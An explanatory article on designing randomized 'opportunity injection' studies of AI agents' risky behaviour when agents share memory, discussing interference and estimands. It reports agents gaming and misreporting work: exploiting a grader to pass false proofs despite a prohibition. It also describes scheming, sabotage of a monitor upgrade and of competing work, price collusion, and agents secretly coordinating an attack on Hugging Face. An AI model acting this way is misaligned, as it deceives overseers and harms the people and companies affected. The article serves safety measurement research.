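# Choosing the randomization unit for opportunity injection when AI agents share memory or context

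## What is opportunity injection, and what does it mean to choose a randomization unit?

Opportunity injection is a method for measuring how often AI agents take risky actions. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to read files, run commands and send messages, choosing each action based on the result of the last. Companies run agents on coding, customer support and office work, often in many copies at once. A risky action is one that nobody asked for and that could do damage, such as using a password left in a file or switching off a monitoring script while repairing the program next to it. An experimenter places opportunities for such actions into the agents' environment at random and counts how many the agents take.

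An *opportunity* is a feature of an agent's environment that makes a specified risky action possible and that the assigned task gives no reason to use. *Injection* means placing an opportunity according to the experimenter's random draw. An *encounter* occurs when an agent comes across an injected opportunity, so a password in a file that the agent never opens produces no encounter. *Uptake* means that the agent takes the risky action the opportunity made possible.

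The experimenter must also choose the *randomization unit*, which is whatever each random draw applies to. It could be a single action, a whole task, one agent or an entire installation, and everything inside it gets the same assignment. This choice would mostly be a matter of convenience and statistical precision if agents worked in isolation, but many keep notes from one task to the next and read notes that other agents wrote. An agent that finds a planted password can therefore leave a note warning the next agent that finds it.

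### Why counting in logs is not enough

Developers already look for risky actions in the ordinary records of their agents' work. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI ran a monitor for five months over tens of millions of internal coding trajectories, each the record of one agent run. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately provoking bad behavior. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions between people and agents, partly to assess whether the agents' actions are risky.

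Counts like these describe what happened under the work that people really gave the agents, and no staged test can replace them. They do not give the rate at which agents take opportunities, because a count of risky actions mixes two quantities. Let N be the number of task runs, e the share of runs in which the agent comes across an opportunity, and u the share of those encounters that end in uptake. With at most one opportunity per run, the expected count is

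N × e × u.

The log records N and the count, but not e or u. Suppose 20,000 task runs produce 4 risky actions. The agents could have met 200 opportunities and taken 2% of them, met 800 and taken 0.5%, or met 4 and taken all of them. A count of zero is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the agents declined every opportunity or that they never met any.

To recover e from opportunities that arose naturally, a reviewer would have to search the logs and recognize every chance an agent passed over, including those that left hardly any trace. Natural opportunities are also unevenly distributed. Stray passwords, for example, probably turn up more often in old, untidy codebases, where the tasks may also be harder, so a comparison between runs with and without such passwords would also reflect any difference in task difficulty.

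Random injection deals with both difficulties. The experimenter knows where each opportunity lies, and the random draw makes the runs that received one similar, on average, to the runs that did not. If the *injection rate*, the share of eligible units that receive an opportunity, is 5%, then 1,000 of 20,000 runs contain an opportunity. If the agents encounter 600 of these and take 12, uptake is 1.2% per injection and 2% per encounter. The remaining 19,000 runs show how often the same action, or a false alarm from the detector, occurs without an injection.

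The 2% is weaker evidence than the 1.2% because it depends on which agents went looking as well as on the random draw, and agents that open many files may differ in other ways from agents that open few. Both are worth recording because agents may come across an opportunity much more often than they misuse it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent Claude models looked or reached outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 21–32% of the test scenarios but fell for the trap in only 0.6–1.6%.

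Randomness in the model's output is another reason to place many opportunities. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) distinguishes the trajectory an agent happened to produce from those it could produce. Deployed agents almost always generate text by random sampling, so the same prompt can lead to different courses of action on different runs, and unsafe behavior tends to be among the improbable ones. If the true uptake rate is 2%, 100 independent encounters will produce no uptake about 13% of the time (0.98^100). This calculation assumes that the encounters are independent, and they may not be when agents share memory.

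### Measuring uptake: the Google DeepMind honeypots

Uptake concerns propensity rather than capability. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference with a model that knows how to teach someone to make a bioweapon but refrains. With a questionnaire, researchers usually describe a scenario to a model and grade its reply. With a honeypot, they can set the model to work and record what it does. The term comes from computer security, where it means a system that lures attackers in order to detect them.

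Krakovna, Lindner, Ho and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal at odds with what the developers want, and published them on 28 May 2026 in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*. The tasks came from Google's real internal codebases for alignment research. The accompanying post, *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies*, describes two set-ups. In code review, the model checks a chain of commits (saved changes to a program), fixes bugs and proposes optimizations. It could sabotage the codebase by putting bugs into its own commit. In agentic coding, the model carries out a task such as adding a feature, using ordinary developer tools inside a sandbox, and could covertly do damage as it works.

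One review task includes an upgrade to the model that Google's code uses to detect scheming. A misaligned model that recognized the code as a monitor for models like itself would have a motive to find an excuse to revert the upgrade. The opportunity came from the task itself, and the researchers inserted no vulnerabilities into the code. A well-behaved model would have no reason to revert the upgrade.

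The team tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 3.0 Pro Preview and 3.0 Flash with and without added prompts. Some prompts gave the model a hidden goal, such as securing legal personhood for language models. Others, which the team calls agency prompts, encouraged the model to be aware of its situation or to pursue goals more strongly. None of the models schemed without these added prompts. With agency prompts but no hidden goal, only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed, and only under 2 of 10 prompt variants. Evaluation awareness, a model's belief (right or wrong) that it is being tested, stayed low and came mostly from the added prompts.

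If the model never noticed the opportunity, a zero from a honeypot could be as hard to interpret as a zero from a log. The researchers checked this by prompting Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to act as a misaligned model. In that role it schemed and sabotaged more often than in the baseline on every honeypot, so a model with a motive could act on the opportunities. This is weaker evidence that an unprompted model noticed them and declined. Scheming and sabotage were also most frequent on the tasks with monitoring code, where the opportunity was best. An uptake rate therefore applies to a particular agent and kind of opportunity, and may not hold for other kinds.

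These are evaluations, not a randomized deployment experiment. The abstract refers to a real internal deployment setting, and the codebases were real, but the runs took place in simulated environments and did not touch production code or training pipelines. The researchers chose the tasks and prompts, and they did not randomly assign opportunities to agents doing live work.

*AutoHoney* comes somewhat closer to injection, since its automated pipeline generates honeypots and deploys them in four production codebases. The researchers again gave the models a goal, through system prompts, planted documentation or cues in the code. Having a goal strongly predicted scheming, while the content of the goal mattered less; even "promote mechanical pencils" produced a good deal of it. Such results show that honeypots can detect scheming when it occurs, but they don't estimate how often agents in ordinary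 use would take the same opportunities.

### Four units, and an example with numbers

The possible randomization units are nested. A *step* is one model call and the action it produces. An *episode* is one task run from start to finish, usually within one context window (the text a model can take into account at once) or a chain of summarized ones. An *agent instance* is one running copy of an agent with its own identity, which may last for many episodes. A *deployment* is one installation of an agent system with its users, tools and stores.

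The numbers in this example are invented. A company runs one deployment with 40 workgroups of 25 agents each. Every workgroup has one *shared store*, meaning a memory, log, file system or message board that more than one agent instance can read. Each agent completes 20 episodes a week, and each episode takes 50 steps. The deployment therefore has 1,000 agents, which complete 20,000 episodes and 1,000,000 steps a week. An agent that meets an opportunity for the first time has a 2% probability of taking it. Once the workgroup's store holds a warning about that opportunity, the probability is 0.5%. Over 1,000 encounters, the expected number of uptakes is 20 at the higher rate and 5 at the lower.

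The workgroups add a level between the single agent and the deployment. A *cluster* is a group of agent instances that the experimenter randomizes together because they can affect one another.

| Unit | What one draw covers in a week | Steps under one draw | Draws available in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | one model call and its action | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Episode | one task run | 50 | 20,000 |
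| Agent instance | 20 episodes of one agent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Workgroup (cluster) | 500 episodes of 25 agents | 25,000 | 40 |
| Deployment | all 20,000 episodes | 1,000,000 | 1 |

Suppose the opportunity is a stray password. If the step is the unit, software between the agent and its tools makes a separate random draw at every tool call to determine whether to add the password to the tool's output. If the episode is the unit, the software draws once, when the task begins, and the password is either available for the whole task or absent. If the agent instance is the unit, one draw applies to everything the agent does during the study, and the password could be placed in the agent's home directory, for example. If the deployment is the unit, either all 1,000 agents work in an environment with planted passwords or none do.

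Experimenters can measure outcomes in smaller units than the ones they randomize. For example, a study might randomize whole agents but record uptake in each episode. If one agent has 20 episodes, they all share one random assignment, so treating them as 20 independent trials would overstate the precision of the result.

*Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) defines an experimental design as a plan for picking one assignment at random from all the possible ones, with known probabilities. If exactly 2 of 10 units receive the treatment, there are 45 possible assignments, and a uniform draw gives each a probability of 1/45. Choosing 2 of the 40 workgroups allows 780 assignments. A single deployment allows only two, opportunities everywhere or nowhere, unless the experimenter switches between them over time.

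### What agents keep from one episode to the next

A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so anything an agent keeps between tasks has to be stored outside the model. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, starts from the setup that developers still usually assume, in which an agent receives a task, reasons, calls tools, delivers a result, and then resets and loses whatever it learned. In that setup, a safety check can look at a single episode by itself.

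Many agents no longer fit this description. The survey's examples include a coding assistant that remembers a codebase's conventions for weeks, a support agent that carries a customer's case across sessions and operators, and a fleet of agents that share a workspace. During an episode, the agent or the software around it writes something to a store, such as a user's preference, the outcome of a tool call, or a lesson from a mistake. In a later episode, the software retrieves the entries that seem relevant and puts them into the context window, where they influence the model's output. *Persistent memory* is information that an agent writes in one episode and can read in a later one.

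An entry of this kind may remain influential as it ages. Ding and colleagues point out that a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because it is retrieved more strongly. They also find that research has focused much more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on recovering from bad entries or discarding them, and they describe rollback as the rarest capability. This is awkward for an experimenter because a note about a planted password may already have given rise to summaries and learned routines by the time anyone deletes it.

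### The assumption of no interference

Standard analyses of randomized experiments assume that each unit responds to its own assignment and to nobody else's. In notation, let z_i be 1 if unit i receives an opportunity and 0 if it does not, and let Y_i be the outcome for that unit, here whether it takes the risky action. In full generality the outcome could depend on the assignments of all n units, so one has to write Y_i(z_1, ..., z_n). The assumption of no interference is

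Y_i(z_1, ..., z_n) = Y_i(z_i).

*Estimating Causal Effects Under Interference Using Bayesian Generalized Propensity Scores* (2018) states the same condition in terms of lists of assignments. If two lists give unit i the same treatment, unit i has the same outcome under both, regardless of what the other units receive. The difference Y_i(1) − Y_i(0) has a single meaning only when this condition holds, and *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) explains that we can then attribute the difference to the treatment of unit i. *Interference*, or spillover, is the failure of this condition. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of infectious diseases, where one person's risk of falling ill can depend on whether their neighbors were vaccinated.

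According to *Elements of estimation theory for causal effects* (2017), each unit has two possible outcomes under this assumption, one for each assignment, but may have as many as 2^n without it, where n is the number of units. For a single workgroup of 25 agents, that is up to 33,554,432 possible outcomes per agent. In either case, the experiment reveals only one outcome per unit.

Statisticians usually pair the no-interference assumption with consistency, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* states as the absence of hidden versions of the treatment. In opportunity injection, "received an opportunity" therefore has to mean one well-defined thing. A password in plain view and a password three directories down are different treatments, and averaging over them makes the result harder to interpret even if the agents share no memory or context.

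In the invented example, suppose agents A and B belong to the same workgroup, and B finds a planted password on Tuesday. Because sampling makes the agents' behavior random, let Y_B be the probability that B takes the opportunity. If A received no password, the store contains no warning and Y_B(z_A = 0, z_B = 1) is 2%. If A found one on Monday and wrote a warning into the store, Y_B(z_A = 1, z_B = 1) is 0.5%. B's uptake differs by a factor of four even though its own assignment is the same in both cases. A's note could instead raise Y_B if it reported that the password worked.

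A few words could plausibly matter this much. In a separate test from Google DeepMind's *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a Gemini model had to summarize a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. Removing one sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. That sentence was part of the test scenario rather than a memory, but a retrieved note also reaches the model as text in its context.

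A and B can also be one agent at different times. If the episode is the unit, Monday's and Tuesday's episodes are two units, and Monday's assignment can affect Tuesday's outcome if the agent reads its own notes. *Carryover* is interference over time, in which an earlier assignment affects later outcomes of the same unit. It can arise without any contact between agents.

Whether the assumption holds depends on what the experimenter counts as a unit. If each agent is a unit, i runs from 1 to 1,000, and the shared stores violate the assumption. If each workgroup is a unit, i runs from 1 to 40, and A's note to B stays within one unit. The assumption then requires only that no workgroup's assignment affects what another workgroup does, which is a far weaker requirement in a company where each group reads its own store. The drawback is that the experimenter makes only 40 random draws instead of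 1,000.

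## What does the experiment estimate once agents affect one another?

Randomizing whole workgroups leaves fewer random draws. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the experimenter wants to estimate, which differs between opportunity injection and an ordinary trial.

In opportunity injection, an agent that received no planted password cannot use one, so uptake in the control group must be zero. Subtracting it from the uptake of the other agents changes nothing. In a drug trial, by contrast, some patients in the control group recover without the drug, and researchers need to know how many.

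Control agents' use of the planted password is zero only while the password stays where the experimenter put it. If agent A copies it into the workgroup's store, agent B can use it without having received an injection. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, analyze a school experiment with a similar outcome, whether students reported wearing a wristband issued by a program against student conflict. Half of 56 American middle schools hosted the program, and researchers drew the participants at random from a pool of eligible students. In schools without the program, essentially no eligible students reported wearing the wristband. In the host schools, participants were about 30 percentage points more likely to report wearing one, and students who did not take part but had a peer who did were about 15 points more likely. If control agents used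 a planted password, that would likewise be a sign that information had spread.

### Three quantities worth estimating

Randomization still has three uses in opportunity injection. Each has its own *estimand*, the quantity the experimenter is trying to estimate.

*First-encounter uptake* is the probability that an agent takes an opportunity when no trace of an earlier injection can reach it, averaged over the contexts in which agents really work. Let Y_i(1; 0) be this probability for agent i when it alone receives an opportunity and every other agent receives none. For n agents, first-encounter uptake is

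(1/n) × [Y_1(1; 0) + Y_2(1; 0) + ... + Y_n(1; 0)].

As in an opinion poll, the random draw selects a fair sample of contexts. An experimenter who planted passwords wherever it was convenient might end up with mostly small, tidy codebases. Traces of natural encounters are part of the context. If a workgroup's store already holds a warning about a real password that someone left exposed, deleting the warning would make the measurement less realistic.

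A *version contrast* compares two forms of an opportunity, such as a password in plain view and the same password three directories down. Agents in both groups can take the risky action, so neither rate is zero by construction. Google DeepMind's spreadsheet test made this kind of comparison, with and without the sentence about wiping the weights. Shared memory can distort the result. Suppose uptake would be 2% for one version and 1% for the other, but warnings in shared memory cut both rates to a quarter of those values. The difference shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.25, although the ratio is still two to one.

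The third estimand is the effect of injection on *other outcomes*, such as task success or risky actions that arise naturally. An agent that has just found a stray password may become more careful for the rest of the week, or it may waste time investigating. The control group provides a meaningful baseline for these outcomes, so the experiment works like a conventional trial. It also shows whether injection disturbs the work it is meant to measure.

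### Direct, indirect, total and overall effects

When agents influence one another, "the effect of injection" on such an outcome could mean several things. *Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (Hudgens and Halloran, 2008) distinguishes four effects under *partial interference*, the assumption that units affect one another within a group but not across groups. In the invented company, this means that agents read only their own workgroup's store.

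Let α be the injection rate within a workgroup. Write Ȳ(1; α) for the average outcome of agents that receive an opportunity at that rate, Ȳ(0; α) for the average outcome of agents that do not, and Ȳ(α) for the average over all agents in the workgroup. Compared with a workgroup that has no injections, the effects are:

- direct effect: Ȳ(1; α) − Ȳ(0; α)
- indirect effect: Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(0; 0)
- total effect: Ȳ(1; α) − Ȳ(0; 0)
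- overall effect: Ȳ(α) − Ȳ(0)

Jia, Boyer and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes*, define the same effects for vaccination but reverse the subtractions so that a vaccine that lowers risk has a positive effect. The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. The overall effect is a weighted average, α × total + (1 − α) × indirect, because a share α of the agents experience the total effect and the rest experience only the indirect effect.

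The following invented numbers show the percentage of agents that take at least one naturally occurring risky action in a week. Finding a planted password or reading a colleague's warning makes an agent more careful.

| | No injections | 20% injected | 60% injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with an opportunity | – | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Agents without one | 4.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| All agents | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
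| Direct effect (points) | – | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Indirect effect (points) | – | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Total effect (points) | – | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Overall effect (points) | – | −1.3 | −2.3 |

Injected agents behave the same way at both injection rates, but the direct effect falls to a third of its size at the 60% rate because more control agents have read warnings and changed their behavior. An experimenter who compared only injected and control agents at that rate would conclude that injection hardly affects natural risky behavior, even though it has cut that behavior by more than half across the workgroup.

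Multiplying the direct effect by the number of injected agents can understate the total reduction in risky actions. If all 1,000 agents work in groups with a 20% injection rate, the direct effect accounts for 200 × 1.5% = 3 fewer agents taking a natural risky action, while the true reduction is 13. At the 60% rate, the direct effect again accounts for 3, while the true reduction is 23. Researchers made the same kind of calculation for COVID-19 vaccines, and often presented the deaths averted directly among vaccinated people as a lower bound on all deaths averted. Using an epidemic model, Jia and colleagues found that this lower bound can fail, for example when transmission increases over time. With agents, it could fail if notes about planted passwords made other agents bolder. To measure an indirect or overall effect, an experimenter needs workgroups with different injection rates.

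When the outcome is uptake, Ȳ(0; α) is zero unless the opportunity leaks, so the direct effect is uptake among the injected agents and the usual indirect effect is zero. Interference instead appears as a difference between Ȳ(1; α) at high α and at low α. Jia and colleagues call the matching quantity in a vaccine trial the indirect effect for the vaccinated. This difference is important in an injection study because it shows whether the experimenter's other opportunities have altered the uptake rate.

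### Recording whether the store already holds a trace

An injection rate is a crude description of what an agent has been through. At a 20% rate, one agent may come across its password before anybody has written a warning, and another may come across its password afterwards. Aronow and Samii handle such cases with an *exposure mapping*, a function that takes the full list of assignments z and the fixed traits θ_i of unit i and returns the condition in which that unit finds itself:

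D_i = f(z, θ_i).

In the school experiment, θ_i recorded each student's peers. For agents, it could record the workgroup and the order in which its members work. A simple mapping then has four conditions, defined by whether the agent gets an opportunity and whether the store is clean or contains a trace. First-encounter uptake is the average outcome in the condition with an opportunity and a clean store.

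Suppose that the 25 agents of a workgroup do one episode each, one after another, and that each receives an opportunity with a probability of 5%, independently of the rest. Assume also that every injected agent comes across its opportunity and leaves a trace. The k-th agent receives an opportunity with a clean store if it draws one and none of the k − 1 agents before it did, which has probability

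0.05 × 0.95^(k − 1).

This is 5% for the first agent and about 1.5% for the last. Over 40 workgroups, the experimenter can expect 50 injections, about 29 to agents with a clean store and 21 to agents whose store already holds a trace.

Because late agents seldom have a clean store, a plain average over the 29 clean cases would mostly describe agents that work early. If the harder tasks come late in the week, that average is skewed. Aronow and Samii correct for this by dividing each observed outcome by the probability of the condition in which it occurred. The first agent's outcome gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20 and the last agent's a weight of about 68, so each rare late case represents the many late agents without a clean store. The method works only if the probability is above zero, so it cannot estimate how the first agent would behave with a trace in the store, which no assignment in this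 design produces.

The weights can make a large difference. Aronow and Samii simulated 500 experiments on real school friendship networks, in which a random tenth of the students received a treatment that also affected their friends. The outcome was the number of after-school activities. A plain comparison of averages overstated the effect on untreated friends by 0.42 activities, and none of its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect. The weighted estimator had no perceptible bias. Students with many friends were more likely to have a treated one, and the plain comparison did not adjust for how this likelihood was related to their activities. Similarly, agents that work late in the week are more likely to find a trace in the store.

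The mapping should use only the random assignments and traits fixed in advance, not what the store actually contained. The contents depend on what the agents did, and a workgroup whose agents write many notes may differ in other ways from one whose agents write few. "Trace" should therefore mean that an earlier agent in the workgroup received an opportunity. Some stores in that condition will contain no note. This does not affect the estimate of first-encounter uptake, provided no other channel connects the agents, because a store that no injected agent has yet written to cannot hold a trace of an injection.

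Aronow and Samii's results mostly assume that the mapping captures all interference. A mapping that records only whether the store contains a warning violates this assumption if five warnings work better than one. The estimator then returns an average over stores with one warning, two warnings and so on, weighted by how often the design produces each. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) distinguishes a mapping's role in defining the effect under study from its usual second role as an assumption about how units interfere. "Uptake with at least one earlier injection in the workgroup" can be a useful quantity even if the number of injections also matters, but its value may change with the injection rate.

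### Can single agents still be the unit?

A mapping requires some knowledge of who can affect whom. Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, study what an experimenter can learn without that knowledge. Their conclusion is more encouraging than the standard textbook view that causal inference is generally impossible when units interfere.

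They start by changing one unit's treatment while holding everybody else's fixed at z_−i, the list of assignments without unit i. The effect on that unit is

τ_i(z_−i) = Y_i(1; z_−i) − Y_i(0; z_−i).

Averaging τ_i over all units gives one average effect for each possible list of assignments. The *expected average treatment effect*, or EATE, is the average of these effects, weighted by each list's probability under the experiment's design. It is the typical effect of changing one unit's assignment in the experiment as run. Without interference, it equals the ordinary average treatment effect.

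Sävje and colleagues prove that standard estimators approach the EATE as the sample size n grows, even if the form of interference is unknown, as long as interference is limited. They measure interference by d, the average number of units (including the unit itself) whose outcomes share at least one influence with a given unit's outcome. When the experimenter assigns each unit independently, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so d must grow more slowly than n for the error to approach zero.

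In the invented company, the first agent in a workgroup can affect all 25 members, so d is 25. The ratio n/d, a rough guide to the worst case, is 1,000/25 = 40, the number of workgroups. Adding workgroups of the same size improves the estimate. If all 1,000 agents shared one store, d would be 1,000 and n/d would be 1. Whether an early agent happened to write a warning could then shift the uptake of every later agent, and adding more agents to that store would not average out this chance effect.

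The ordinary standard error may be much too small even when the estimate is good. Sävje and colleagues suggest multiplying the usual variance by a measure of interference. If every workgroup has 25 agents, the factor is 25, so the confidence interval becomes five times as wide. This correction covers bad cases, so it will often be larger than necessary.

They also warn against designs in which one unit's assignment constrains another's. Suppose the experimenter fixes the number of injections in advance, and each injection raises every agent's outcome by one. The EATE is 1, but injected and control agents have identical outcomes, so the estimated effect is zero. Assigning each agent independently avoids this problem, which can arise when two agents from the same workgroup are paired and exactly one is injected.

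Critics of individual randomization can accept this mathematics and still object that the EATE is the wrong average. Felton (2026) makes this point in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* about trials in which one teenager quits social media while her peers keep using it. Such a trial estimates the effect of a local intervention, which may help a parent decide about one child. The public argument, however, is about mass adoption, which also changes life for teenagers who never join, and Felton recommends randomizing groups to study it.

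Some agent studies need to compare outcomes when every agent is treated with outcomes when none is. A developer who plans to place a notice about monitoring next to every stored password wants to know what happens when all agents see it. Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026), in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, estimate such a contrast for the humans in a mixed population without observing the network. They fit a model of how average outcomes evolve and use it to predict outcomes under full treatment and no treatment. They tested the method on a simulated platform where language models played both the humans and the AI agents. The model assumes that one unit's influence on another shrinks as the population grows, which would fit a large platform better than a workgroup in which one warning can cut a reader's uptake to a quarter.

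For uptake, the mismatch runs in the opposite direction. The experimenter wants to know what an agent would do with one opportunity in a deployment that contains no experiment, since nobody plans to fill a deployment with planted passwords. This quantity, first-encounter uptake, is the average of τ_i when every other assignment is zero, and the EATE approaches it as the injection rate falls towards zero.

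Sävje and colleagues stress that the EATE depends on the design, and they bound how much it can differ between designs. For two designs that inject shares p and q of the units, one version of the bound is 2 × k × c × |p − q|, where k is the largest effect on any unit and c is the largest number of units that one unit can affect, including itself. With c = 25, p = 5% and q = 0, the bound is 2.5k. It adds no information in this case, because both averages lie between −k and k and so cannot differ by more than 2k.

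The invented company shows how large the difference can be. Uptake is 2% on first encounter and 0.5% once the store holds a warning. The agents again work one after another, and every injected agent leaves a warning.

| Injection rate | Expected injections | With a clean store | Average uptake, all injections | Expected uptakes with a clean store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 8.9 | 1.8% | 0.18 |
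| 5% | 50 | 28.9 | 1.4% | 0.58 |
| 20% | 200 | 39.8 | 0.8% | 0.80 |

Both sides are right about this case. At a 5% rate, randomizing single agents does estimate a well-defined average, and with enough workgroups the estimate settles at about 1.4%. Adding more workgroups will not bring it to the agents' propensity of 2%, so a safety team that reported 1.4% as the propensity would understate it by almost a third. At a 20% rate, the team would understate it by more than half. If notes encouraged other agents to use the passwords, the estimate would be too high instead.

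Counting only the injections made while the store is clean, and weighting them correctly, recovers the 2% uptake rate. This leaves little data, because each workgroup can supply at most one such case per round. The experimenter needs 1,000 first encounters to expect 20 uptakes. Forty workgroups would take at least 25 rounds to produce them, and every round would have to begin without traces of the one before. Raising the injection rate adds few usable cases and moves the average over all injections further from 2%.

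### Similar behavior is not interference

Copies of one model tend to act alike. If one copy uses a planted password because its training left it careless with credentials, other copies will probably do the same, even on separate machines with no shared storage. Their behavior is correlated, but there is interference only if changing one copy's assignment changes what another does.

The distinction matters because random assignment handles similarity between units quite well. In the framework of Sävje and colleagues, each unit's possible outcomes are fixed and only the assignment is random. If the experimenter draws every assignment independently and no unit affects another, the observed outcomes are independent, even if all units would respond the same way. Under these conditions, including many identical copies of an agent does not bias the estimate.

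Similarity within workgroups reduces precision when the experimenter randomizes whole groups. Suppose that agents share no notes, and that uptake is 4% in 20 of the 40 workgroups, where the codebases are untidy, and zero in the other 20. The average is 2%. An experimenter who injects every agent in 2 randomly chosen workgroups will pick two untidy ones about 24% of the time, two tidy ones about 24% of the time, and one of each the rest of the time. The expected result is the correct 2%, but roughly half of such experiments would produce an estimate of 4% or zero. Statisticians call this inflation of the variance the design effect, and drawing more workgroups reduces the error. When agents share warnings through a common store, however, the average over all injections is centered on the wrong value, and a larger sample reduces the spread around that value without correcting it.

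In a log, influence between agents can look the same as a change that affects all of them. If uptake rises in every workgroup on the same afternoon, a note may have spread, or the company may have installed a new version of the model. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to assign opportunities at random and compare agents whose colleagues received them with agents whose colleagues did not. A new model version would affect both groups alike, whereas a note can change the behavior only of agents that can read it.

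## How does one agent's encounter reach another agent?

An agent can react to another agent's encounter only if some trace of that encounter reaches it. The trace may be a deliberate note or a by-product, such as a log entry, a cached file or a search query that a website saved. Whether the trace causes interference depends on where it is stored and which agents can read it.

A channel connects two randomization units when a model call in one can read what an earlier call in the other wrote. The table lists the main channels in order of reach.

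| Channel | What it carries | Who can read it | How long it lasts | What it connects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own context | tool results, reasoning, earlier actions | the same agent, during one task | until the episode ends or a summary omits it | steps |
| Persistent memory | notes, lessons, records of past tasks | the same agent instance | until someone deletes it, or longer if other entries derive from it | episodes |
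| Shared logs and files | notes, command histories, caches, finished work | every agent with access | as long as the retention settings allow | agent instances, and workgroups if they have common storage |
| Direct messages | questions, requests, instructions, files | the recipients and anyone they forward them to | as long as a recipient keeps them | agent instances, including those in different workgroups |
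| The public web | posts, saved search queries | anyone, including other companies' agents | beyond the experimenter's control | deployments |

Randomizing whole episodes prevents spillover between conditions through the context window, because everything in the window then has the same random assignment. Randomizing agent instances also prevents spillover through private memory. Randomizing workgroups prevents it through a store that only one workgroup reads, but no choice of unit inside a company prevents it through the public web.

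### An agent's own context and memory

Suppose software adds a password to a tool's output at step 10 of a 50-step episode. The password stays in the context window until the episode ends, unless the software summarizes the older text and the summary leaves it out. The agent could ignore the password at step 10 and use it at step 30, after the task has become harder. While the password remains in context, every later step therefore contains the opportunity, regardless of that step's own random draw.

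Persistent memory carries the trace of an encounter into later episodes, and deleting a note may not end its influence. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes the record of what an agent did from the rules and summaries the agent draws from it. An agent might use a planted password and then store the rule that passwords in configuration files are free to use. In later episodes, the software retrieves the rule, the agent acts on it, and the software saves a record of those actions. If the experimenter then deletes the rule, the agent may derive it again from the remaining records.

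Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction*. They found associations between earlier and later rules that are consistent with it but do not prove that one rule led to the next.

Their experiments also show how much stored experience can change an agent's task success. One test used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. With the model Llama-4-Scout, a basic agent completed 29.3% of the test tasks, while an agent using ExpeL, a method that stores lessons from earlier tasks, completed 7.2%. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, ExpeL raised success from 70.4% to 88.0%. These figures do not measure risky actions, but they are a reason not to assume that a given memory system will change every model's behavior in the same direction.

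### Shared logs and files

Agents that use the same files or machines can affect one another without trying to communicate. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a model, initially unaware of one another, each received instructions to rewrite the same program on the same server in a different programming language. All the models tested soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage the competing work. An agent that disturbs a shared machine after finding a planted opportunity could similarly change how other agents behave, even if it never mentions the opportunity.

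Ordinary business data can also carry information between agents. Anthropic placed three to eight agents with the same wholesale costs in a pricing game. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

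Matching prices alone do not prove interference, because copies of the same model tend to act alike. In a writing exercise with no assigned subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

A Google DeepMind study offers more direct evidence of spread through shared files. According to Clark in *Import AI 472*, the researchers set 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 mathematical problems, from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. The system prompt forbade cheating and said that any attempt to bypass verification would earn no credit. The agents had a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a solution, the system added the file to the library, where every agent could read it.

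The run began at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems, and then one of them discovered a way to make the grader accept false proofs. Over the next 27 minutes the method spread through the library, and later through messages, until the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. Clark gives the researchers' classification of the 100 agents:

- 9% used the exploit despite the prompt
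- 5% hesitated at first and then used it
- 24% refused and raised the alarm
- 62% remained unaware of it

Of the 38 agents that knew about the exploit, 14 used it and 24 did not. The grader had the same weakness for every agent from the start, but apparently no agent exploited it during the first 57 minutes. In injection-study terms, the library turned one agent's encounter into dozens without the discoverer having to decide to tell anyone.

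Clark describes a single run, with no comparison group of agents that lacked a library, so we can't tell how many of the 14 would have found the exploit alone. The agents also competed for problems, which left the pool once solved. Some honest agents gave up after repeatedly losing problems to cheats, and they would have faced this pressure even if they had never seen how the cheating worked.

This kind of competition can also cause interference in an injection study. If a planted access code works only once, the first agent to use it takes the opportunity away from the other agents. The experimenter would then count the later agents as having declined something that was no longer available.

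### Messages between agents that were meant to be isolated

An experimenter's list of intended message channels can miss channels that agents create themselves. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI created such a channel and used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

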